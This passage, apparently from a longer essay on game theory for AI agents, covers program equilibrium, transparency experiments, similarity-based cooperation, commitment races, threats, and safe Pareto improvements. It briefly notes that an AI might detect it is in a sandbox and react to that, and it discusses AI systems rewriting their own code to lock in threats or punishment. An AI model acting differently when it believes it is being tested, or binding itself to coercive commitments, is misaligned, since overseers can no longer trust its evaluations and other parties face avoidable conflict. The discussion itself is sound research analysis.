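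Kovařík and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the AI in their sandbox either doesn't learn that it is in a simulation or cannot react to the fact. They expect this condition to become harder to meet as situations grow more complicated and AI agents more capable.

### How far the argument applies to a record

A record of past acts is also a signal about a program, so we can again ask what Bobble could change without altering the record Alice reads. If Alice is its last client, Bobble can change everything, because the record is complete before Bobble decides what to do with her money. If she also knows that Bobble cares only about its own profit, she should walk out, as the last client did in the game with a fixed final day.

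Alice cannot detect the theft in time, but if more clients will follow, the next one will see it in the record. Bobble may then lose more by driving away later clients than it gains by stealing. The theorem doesn't apply here because it concerns a single interaction, in which nobody responds to the deviation afterwards.

Some changes can't be detected however long the business continues, such as a change in what the AI would do with an account larger than any it has handled. Mistaken beliefs persist in a self-confirming equilibrium for the same reason.

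The theorem also assumes that both players choose their programs for gain. A commitment type keeps to its policy even when nobody could detect a deviation. If an agent's record makes it likely enough that the agent is this type, its counterpart can be justified in trusting it in their last meeting.

Knowing that a player could deviate undetectably can even help the other side predict what that player will do. In Luo and Wolitzky's border example, the neighbours ruled out random fighting because the country would have gained by secretly moving its fights to alarm years, and they concluded that its threat was real. Alice likewise assumes that Bobble, the AI, has already made every profitable change she can't see, and she concludes that it will steal.

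### An experiment with partial transparency

Duclaux and colleagues also measured how much information programs need to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They used a library of eight programs: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, FairBot, CUPOD, and four that check how their opponent would treat an unconditional cooperator or defector and choose their move accordingly.

Each program received a probability for each possible opponent. It cooperated if the opponents it would cooperate with had a total probability of at least α, which Duclaux and colleagues call its caution. Suppose FairBot receives probabilities of 60% for another FairBot, 30% for the program that always cooperates and 10% for the one that always defects. It would cooperate with the first two, which total 90%, so it cooperates if its caution is 0.8 but defects if its caution is 0.95. FairBot can now lose to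 a defector, which was impossible when it could read its opponent's code.

They compared two kinds of signal. With behavioural signals, the belief gave more weight to programs that act like the true opponent against the eight programs in the library. With syntactic signals, it gave more weight to programs whose code has a similar structure. To put both on one scale, they measured the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes on average,

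t = 1 − H(opponent | signal) / H(opponent)

where H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in bits. Eight equally likely programs make for three bits of uncertainty, so a signal that revealed only which half of the library the opponent came from would score 1/3.

The following table shows the lowest level of transparency at which an equilibrium with full cooperation exists:

| Caution | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
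|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 results in mutual defection. At 0.48, an equilibrium with full cooperation appears, and in simulations where successful programs spread, every population ends up at that equilibrium. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every transparency level, but no simulated population settled on it above the threshold.

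Below the threshold, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges with behavioural signals. There they kept cycling among several programs, and both players cooperated about 20% of the time.

Programs with low caution need less information if the signal concerns the code than if it concerns behaviour. The reverse is true for programs with a caution of 0.8 or 0.9.

Programs that require certainty need full transparency, but this is largely because of how Duclaux and colleagues built the signals. Without full transparency, every belief gives every program in the library some positive probability, so FairBot can't rule out the program that always defects. A signal that ruled out this program and the others FairBot defects against could make FairBot cooperate even at a caution of 1, without identifying the exact opponent.

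The thresholds also depend on the library of programs, which Duclaux and colleagues chose by hand. An owner with other programs to choose from might find a profitable deviation. In their tests with readable code, for example, they added a program that defects against FairBot but cooperates with almost everyone else, even unconditional defectors. The defectors earn 3 from each meeting with this program, which helps them compete with FairBot. A few simulated populations stayed near full defection for a very long time.

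The open problem about proof length also limits this result. Whether FairBot cooperates with two of the other programs depends on whether it can prove, within its own limit, that another search fails. Duclaux and colleagues assumed that it cannot. When they assumed that it can, full cooperation still appeared at high transparency, but there was no longer a single threshold. At the higher levels of caution, cooperative equilibria also appeared in some ranges of low transparency, separated from the upper range by gaps with none. The experiment therefore supports the claim that enough information makes cooperation possible in this library, but the sharp threshold depends on an unproven assumption.

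### Knowing only how alike the programs are

Two programs can cooperate even when each receives only a single number, which measures how differently they make the present decision. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies games of this kind. A mediator might supply the number, or the programs might be able to detect that they come from the same code base. This is more practical for neural networks, because a network doesn't have to take another network as large as itself as input.

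Their main example is equivalent to the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, in which cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 3. Each player chooses a threshold, and its program cooperates if the difference it observes is no greater than that threshold. The observed difference is

|θ₁ − θ₂| + Z

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two thresholds and Z is random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. If both choose a threshold of 1, the difference never exceeds it, so both always cooperate.

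Suppose player 1 lowers its threshold to 1 − x, with x no more than one half. The thresholds now differ by x. Player 1 cooperates if x + Z is at most 1 − x, which has a probability of 1 − 2x. Player 2 cooperates if x + Z is at most 1, which has a probability of 1 − x. Player 1's average payoff is therefore

3(1 − x) − (1 − 2x) = 2 − x

which is less than the 2 it had before. Larger reductions leave it with less than 1.5, and raising the threshold also makes player 2 cooperate less. The players therefore have no reason to move from a threshold of 1, and both cooperate although neither ever sees the other's code.

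Cooperation survives only because player 1 can't defect more often without making its program look less like player 2's. The similarity score must therefore measure something about how the programs make this decision. If it measured only their shared code base, a player might add one line that makes its program defect and barely change the score.

Each time player 1 defects two percentage points more often, player 2 defects one point more often. Cooperation is therefore stable only if the other player gains at least twice what the cooperator gives up. Stability depends on the shape of the noise but not the amount, because the players can scale their thresholds to match the amount. If the other player gains exactly twice what the cooperator gives up and the noise follows a bell curve, players in equilibrium cooperate at most half the time.

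Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem: with a suitable measure of difference, programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least its minimax payoff. The measure needs only two values. It can be 0 if both players submitted the agreed programs and 1 otherwise, and each program punishes the other player when it receives a 1. This is the old copy test carried out by a mediator. The agreed programs can be nothing alike, so the test could support a deal between Alice and Bobble, but such a measure has little to do with similarity in the ordinary sense.

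A narrower result holds for measures that behave more like similarity. It assumes, among other things, that the measure treats both players alike, that no program looks more similar to a given program than its own copy does, and that the game is symmetric, with each player's payoff being the sum of separate contributions from each player's action, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The best equilibrium then gives both players the same payoff, because a player earning less could do better by submitting a copy of the other's program. When players can read each other's code, many unequal agreements are possible in the same game, so knowing less can make it easier for them to settle on one outcome.

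This analysis avoids the dispute over Newcomb's problem by asking what an owner should submit. The owner's choice affects the number that both programs observe, so even a causal reasoner has reason to submit a program that cooperates with similar ones. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) instead takes the agent's point of view, to describe how language models behave when they receive signals about their similarity to other players. In its model, an agent considering a change of strategy treats its own switch as evidence that similar agents will switch too. An evidential reasoner would accept this way of thinking, but a causal reasoner would not. With no similarity, the stable outcomes in which all players use the same strategy are the ordinary symmetric Nash equilibria. Exact copies must play whichever shared strategy is best for all of them.

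Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way. They built a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma in which each action is a function, with payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −5 each for mutual defection. Two networks observed a noisy measure of the difference between them and took turns learning to maximize their own payoffs against each other. All 26 runs that started from random networks ended at or very near mutual defection.

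In another 28 runs, each network first trained on two easier tasks, playing against a copy of itself and against random networks. It learned to cooperate with networks like itself and defect against others. After this stage, the two networks cooperated almost fully with each other, but they quickly unlearned some of this cooperation when they trained against each other. Of the 28 runs, 26 ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77. Selfish training could therefore preserve some cooperation between similar networks, but it did not produce it from scratch.

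## Who commits first when each side models the other

Alice and Bobble can both gain when Alice correctly predicts that Bobble's AI will cooperate. But when two parties want incompatible things, one can gain at the other's expense by being predictable, so each may try to become predictable first.

### The game of Chicken

Ann and Ben drive straight at each other, and each must decide whether to swerve. With Ann's payoff first:

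| | Ben swerves | Ben goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Ann swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Ann goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Each driver does best by doing the opposite of the other. The game has two equilibria in which neither driver randomises, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. If Ann thinks Ben will swerve with probability q, she expects a payoff of q − 10(1 − q) from going straight and −(1 − q) from swerving, so she should go straight only if q is above 90%.

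If Ben is certain that Ann will go straight, he swerves and she gets 1. She could convince him by letting him see her throw her steering wheel out of the window. If he can read her decision procedure, one that always goes straight works just as well. Ben loses because he predicts her correctly and adapts, much as Bobble became the leader once Alice was sure to test its AI. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, prove that a leader who can commit to any lottery does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the game without commitment.

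Being stubborn helps Ann only if Ben predicts her well, though. Suppose Ben predicts Ann correctly with probability p and always does the opposite of what he predicts. If she is disposed to go straight, her average payoff is p − 10(1 − p), and if she is disposed to swerve, it is −p. Going straight is better for her only if p is above 5/6 (about 83%).

### When the other side sees the first move imperfectly

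Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even slight noise in observing a first move eliminates its advantage. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this claim with the following game, in German marks, with the leader's payoff first:

| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays left | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
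| Leader plays right | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The follower wants to match the leader's move. If she sees that move, the leader should play left, because left earns the leader 4.80 and right earns 3.20.

Now suppose that one report in a hundred is wrong. A follower who is certain that the leader plays left will dismiss a report of "right" as an error and play left anyway. The leader can then switch to right and earn 6.40. So the leader cannot play left in any equilibrium in which neither side randomises, however rare the errors are. In the only such equilibrium, both play right.

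Bobble's reputation faded for the same reason when its evening reports were noisy. Clients who were sure it would cooperate dismissed a report of theft.

Noise affects Chicken differently. Ann can still go straight while Ben swerves, because that is an equilibrium even when neither sees the other's move. But noise adds an equilibrium in which Ann swerves and Ben goes straight whatever the report says, so moving first no longer settles who wins. In that equilibrium Ben is sure that Ann will swerve, so he treats any report to the contrary as a mistake.

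Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding equilibria in which players randomise. In Huck and Müller's game with 1% noise, the leader plays left 99% of the time in one such equilibrium. Because the leader plays right as often as the report is wrong, a report of "right" is equally likely to be true or false, and the follower can't dismiss it. She responds to that report by playing left 49% of the time, and the leader averages 4.78, almost as much as with perfect observation.

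Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found a similar result for many players. Unless payoffs coincide in special ways, a game where commitments are observed with a little noise still has equilibria close to at least one outcome that perfect observation would support.

Huck and Müller had 120 economics students play the game for five rounds, with a new partner each time. Another 22 people played ten rounds with 10% noise. The table shows how many leaders tried to use their advantage by playing left:

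| Wrong reports | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| none | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

With 10% noise, most leaders at first gave up the advantage of moving first, as Bagwell's argument predicts, but with experience most of them used it. Followers generally acted as if the reports were accurate. In the games with noise, they responded to a report of "left" by playing "right" in only 16 of 212 cases. Their trust in the reports made commitment profitable, but there were too few reports of "right" to show whether followers were randomising as van Damme and Hurkens predict.

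Making the follower pay to observe the leader's move can undermine commitment as much as noise can. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, even a small cost of observing leads to the same equilibrium payoffs as when the follower can't observe the move at all. Much as in Alice's paid test, a follower who is sure what she would see has no reason to pay. Commitment regains its value in models where players sometimes make mistakes.

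### Refusing to look

If Ben drives blindfolded and Ann knows it, she gains nothing by throwing away her steering wheel. A party can therefore protect itself by refusing to learn what the other side has done, provided the other side knows about the refusal.

*Do People Make Strategic Moves?* (Poulsen and Roos, 2009) tested whether people understand this. Two players, A and B, each demanded a share of 100 points. If the demands totaled at most 100, both got what they asked for; otherwise they got nothing. B first decided whether he would see A's demand before making his own. Then A made a demand, and B followed.

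If B looks, A can demand 99, since B would rather take the last point than get nothing. If B refuses to look and A knows this, A can't force B to accept a small share. Many divisions are then equilibria, but Poulsen and Roos expected the players to choose an equal split because it is the obvious one. If A can't tell whether B will look, refusing has no effect on A's demand, so B should look.

When A could see their decision, the share of B players who refused to look rose from under 40% at first to over 85% by the end of 15 rounds. When A could not see the decision, only 18% refused on average. Most people learned with practice to avoid information when doing so helped them.

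### Commitment races

Refusing to look protects Ben, but Ann can do the same. If both bind themselves to go straight before learning what the other has done, they crash. *The Commitment Races problem*, by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, describes the general problem for agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such agents give in to commitments they learn about, and make their own when they expect others to give in. Each therefore wants to bind itself before it learns too much about the other.

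A commitment influences the other side's choice only if that side learns of it or predicts it, so the order in time doesn't necessarily settle who commits first. Ann can bind herself on Tuesday and still influence a choice Ben made on Monday, if he predicted her commitment and adapted to it.

Thinking longer would help both sides find a good agreement, but it also gives each side more time to discover a commitment by the other that it would then have to accommodate. Kokotajlo argues that agents may therefore bind themselves much sooner than would otherwise be wise. *On the Nash bargaining solution with noise* (2002) finds this pressure in a formal bargaining model. Players can wait until they know how much there is to divide, yet commitment still occurs in equilibrium despite the risk that negotiations break down.

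The danger of a crash also gives drivers a reason not to bind themselves. Suppose a share c of drivers bind themselves to go straight without looking. The rest wait, then swerve whether they meet a bound driver or each other. A bound driver averages (1 − c) − 10c, and one who waits averages −c. Binding is better only if c is below 10%. If everyone knows the share and it settles at 10%, about 1% of meetings end in a crash. Crashes are more common if drivers underestimate how many others have bound themselves.

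Even agents that mean to be fair can end up in conflict. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them, but use different standards for what counts as bullying. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

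Suppose two sides must divide 100 fields, each worth 1 to either side, but the first side can farm at most 50. The Nash solution gives each side 50 fields. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution divides the fields in proportion to the most each side could gain, 50 and 100, so the first gets about 33 and the second about 67. If the first insists on its Nash share and the second on its Kalai-Smorodinsky share, they demand about 117 fields between them. Each regards the other's demand as bullying, and both have committed to fight.

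One objection is that capable agents would foresee this and make better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early may leave them too little time to work out better ones. Another objection is that people rarely fight over threats today. He answers that AI systems could bind themselves more easily than people can, by changing their code, and might have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. He presents the argument as tentative and isn't certain the problem is serious.

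### Logical time

Abram Demski, who studies decision theory, uses the term "logical time" for the order in which choices depend on one another. He offers it as an informal aid to thinking, without a precise definition. A chess player might imagine moving a bishop, see that this would lose, and choose another move. The imagined game comes before the real move in logical time because the real move depends on it.

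When you predict what someone will do, you are in effect moving after them. That is useful if you want an accurate forecast, but in Chicken it is better to move first, so that the other driver adapts to you. If both drivers try to predict each other, it is unclear who moves first.

*In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* calls such a relationship a loop. Two FairBots resolve their loop by proving that both cooperate. The paper also describes ContrarianBot, which defects if it can prove that the other program cooperates, and cooperates otherwise. If "cooperate" means "swerve", this is a natural program for Chicken, because it goes straight only after proving that the other program will swerve. Two ContrarianBots can't prove that either one swerves, because any such proof would make them go straight. Both proof searches fail, so both programs swerve and each owner gets 0.

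Either owner could do better by submitting a program that always goes straight. ContrarianBot would find no proof that this program swerves, so it would swerve, and the other owner would get a payoff of 1. If both owners make this change, both programs go straight and crash into each other. Readable code therefore doesn't remove the race to commit first, because the owners still choose their programs without seeing each other's choice.

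Demski also claims that every game is a repeated game in logical time. An agent can forecast a single meeting by considering simpler versions of it, including versions in which both players have had less time to think. It can treat these as earlier rounds and respond to them, as tit-for-tat responds to a partner's last move. Two agents that reason this way could cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

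The agents would also have to imagine compatible series of earlier rounds, and nothing guarantees that they would. In Chicken, each driver might imagine a history in which the other learned to swerve. Even if the imagined histories were compatible, repeated games have many equilibria, as Demski points out, including some with almost constant defection.

### Refusing to give in to threats

Suppose a blackmailer considers demanding $10,000 from Alice and threatening a leak that would cost her $50,000 and him $5,000. He first models her decision procedure. If she would pay, the threat gains him $10,000. If she would refuse, it gains him nothing, and carrying it out would cost him $5,000, so he leaves her alone. A policy of refusal therefore protects her at no cost, because he never makes the threat.

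For this to work, Alice must be an agent that would refuse even after a threat arrived. A causal reasoner that believed the threat and had not bound itself would pay $10,000 to avoid losing $50,000. A functional reasoner would refuse if it thought the blackmailer's prediction depended on this decision, because being an agent that refuses deters such threats.

Refusal doesn't deter a blackmailer who committed to his threat without considering his victim's policy. Suppose he has committed to threaten everybody he meets and to carry out the threat whenever someone refuses. Alice's policy had no influence on that commitment, so refusing costs her $50,000 instead of $10,000. If a share f of blackmailers have made this commitment, and the rest predict her policy correctly and threaten her only if she would pay, refusing costs her an average of $50,000f, while a policy of paying costs her $10,000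 every time. Refusal is better if f is below 20%.

A blackmailer who doesn't look still cares how many people refuse. If a share r of his victims refuse, his average profit in thousands of dollars is

10(1 − r) − 5r

which is positive until two thirds of them refuse. One person's refusal barely changes this share, so it does almost nothing to deter him. Refusal can work as a common policy, and a functional reasoner has more reason to adopt it if many potential victims reason as it does.

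### Committing before looking

Some writers on acausal trade worry that an agent could come under threat just by modelling a distant agent. If it simulates someone committed to harming it unless it complies, it learns of a threat it could have remained unaware of. An informal proposal published online in April 2025 recommends that an agent first commit to refusing all threats, and only then simulate anyone who might make them. A threatener who predicts this refusal would gain nothing by making a threat.

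The proposal's author also argued that this would remove most of the time pressure in a commitment race. As long as an agent doesn't simulate the others, they can't influence it and it can think for as long as it likes before binding itself, so its main deadline is when it decides to simulate them.

Within days, the author had doubts about the method, noting on April 13 that it requires an agent to work out a wise commitment without accidentally imagining the other side accurately enough to be influenced by it. The author still gave the method a 75% chance of working, but by April 16 had found a potentially fatal flaw and wrote that commitment races might remain a serious problem.

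Avoiding a full simulation may not be enough, since any reasoning about which demands others will accept models them to some degree. An agent that avoids all such reasoning has little basis for choosing a commitment compatible with theirs.

The author then relied on a different part of the proposal, which limits the damage when commitments clash. Suppose each side claims 51% of a pie. They first take half each, and each destroys whatever the other has above 49%. Each then destroys another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. If both end up with x percent, then

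x = 49 − 0.5(51 − x)

so x is 47. The demands exceeded the pie by two points and the conflict destroys six, but most of the pie survives. The extra punishment is there to discourage a side from demanding too much in the hope that the other has asked for very little.

Under the same rule, both sides get less the further their combined demands exceed the total. If both claim 60%, each gets only 20%, and if both claim two thirds, neither gets anything. The rule also assumes that the two sides agree on how to measure what they are dividing, and the AI systems dividing the fields did not agree on this.

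### Whether a better decision theory solves bargaining

Another common proposal is to demand a fair share and reject unfair offers often enough to make them unprofitable. If a fair split of $10 is $5 each, a player offered $4 could accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer would then expect slightly less than $5 (5/6 × $6) and would do better to offer an even split.

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, points out that this policy influences only a counterpart who takes it into account before making a demand. If the counterpart has committed to a demand without considering the policy, the result is conflict. Functional decision theory would help if both sides' decision procedures were so similar that one side's choice of a fair demand implied that the other would choose the same. DiGiovanni sees no good reason to expect such a close link between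 agents with different origins and values.

He makes a similar argument about updatelessness, which means following the policy that would have looked best before the agent learned anything about its present situation. An updateless agent doesn't need to rush into a commitment, because it can later work out what it would have been wise to commit to. This helps if the only danger is that agents forget to consider a better agreement. But if both drivers in Chicken ignore what they learn about each other's commitment, they face the original game again. Each goes straight if initially more than 90% confident that the other would swerve, and nothing ensures that their initial beliefs are compatible.

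One critic replied that an agent may have other reasons to moderate its demands. It might learn from the counterpart's source code that the counterpart rejects excessive demands, or have evidence that most agents accept only roughly fair splits. DiGiovanni accepted that both possibilities matter. He expects capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because aggressive demands are risky, but he objects to the claim that a sound decision theory guarantees this.

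Another reply is that an agent with a good decision procedure should never be worse off for learning something. On this view, Ben shouldn't automatically swerve when he learns that Ann has bound herself to go straight. If he goes straight with probability z, she expects (1 − z) − 10z. When z is above 1/11, that is less than the 0 she would get if both swerved. Ben can therefore give her a reason not to bind herself by going straight slightly more than 9% of the time, as long as she predicts his response before she commits.

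If Ann doesn't predict Ben's policy, it hurts him too, because he averages about −1.8 when he could have had −1 by swerving. Ann might also have a policy of punishing anyone whose idea of fairness differs too much from hers. Whether Ben should resist therefore depends on what he believes about her before he looks, so this reply doesn't escape the problem DiGiovanni describes.

### Commitments that can be withdrawn

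The proposed Boomerang protocol gives parties time to notice a clash before their commitments become final. It requires a shared system for registering commitments, such as a blockchain or a powerful international body. Every commitment has a fixed waiting period during which its author can withdraw it.

Suppose the waiting period is one minute. Ann registers a commitment to go straight, and Ben registers the same commitment a second later, before he has seen hers. Ordinarily they would crash. Under the protocol, each must submit an encrypted final decision before the waiting period ends and reveal it afterwards. Only Ben, who registered second, may make his decision depend on Ann's. He can submit "withdraw if Ann does not", while she submits "do not withdraw". When they reveal these decisions, her commitment becomes binding and his lapses, so he swerves.

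The encryption prevents a second race. If Ann could prove early that she would not withdraw, each driver would hurry to make a final decision before the other. The protocol therefore lets anyone who learns a decision too soon cancel the commitment. Another rule lets Ann make her decision depend on a later offer from Ben, so they can replace a hasty outcome with one both prefer.

The protocol doesn't remove the advantage of being first, since Ann still wins by registering a second earlier. It also can't force Ben to back down, and he might refuse in order to build a reputation for toughness. He could pay a trusted intermediary to submit his decision and announce it publicly, which would make it credible before the deadline. Above all, the protocol works only if binding commitments are harder to make elsewhere, because someone who can still throw away a steering wheel can commit immediately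 instead of waiting a minute.

### Replacing a conflict with a cheaper one

Parties that can't agree on who should yield might still agree to make their conflict less destructive. Two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory could instead hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting it as a war would have. Oesterheld and Conitzer called this kind of arrangement a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how the parties act that leaves none of them worse off than under their original plans, whatever those plans were.

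DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study how programs that read each other's code could arrange this. In their example, two AI assistants try to schedule a meeting. It takes place only if both choose the same slot, and otherwise both owners get nothing. The payoffs from meeting depend on the slot:

| Slot that both assistants choose | First owner gets | Second owner gets |
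|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

Each owner may submit a program that insists on its favourite slot, believing the other will probably yield. If both do, there is no meeting.

To avoid this, each owner can put the original program inside a renegotiation program, which works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other side has also submitted a renegotiation program.
2. If so, it works out what the two original programs would do against each other.
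3. If both renegotiation programs propose the same improvement on that outcome, it plays its part of the improvement.
4. Otherwise, it does what its original program would have done.

If the meeting would otherwise fail, the two assistants could use slot 3, which gives each owner 1 instead of 0. Neither has to drop its original demand in advance, so a counterpart that would have yielded still yields.

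The owners may disagree about which improvement to use, which could recreate the original dispute. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this by letting each program list a set of acceptable improvements, which can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, the programs choose an outcome from the overlap. An outcome is efficient if no alternative makes one side better off without making the other worse off. Under certain assumptions about the owners' beliefs, neither owner has a reason to refuse improvements up to the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. This guarantees each owner at least 1 in the scheduling game. In Chicken, it guarantees each driver at least −1, the payoff for swerving while the other goes straight, instead of −10.

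DiGiovanni and colleagues show that the method can't guarantee more than this minimum in general. When the parties' interests conflict, there are always beliefs under which they do no better, even if they renegotiate repeatedly.

The guarantee also assumes that nobody punishes a program for being willing to renegotiate. Suppose Ann and Ben arrange to replace a crash with an outcome that gives each of them −1. If they keep their original plans, neither can lose. But if Ben knows that a crash is no longer possible, going straight is never worse for him than swerving, and it is better whenever Ann swerves. Ann reasons the same way, so both go straight and each gets −1. Without the arrangement, they could have played the equilibrium in which each goes straight 10% of the time, and averaged −0.1.

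DiGiovanni has raised the same worry about a related procedure in which the parties make a series of counteroffers. One party might refuse to take part because it expects the other to become more aggressive once the worst outcome is ruled out. The other could promise not to demand more than it would have without the procedure. To trust that promise, the first party would have to verify what the other would have done if it had still feared a damaging conflict.
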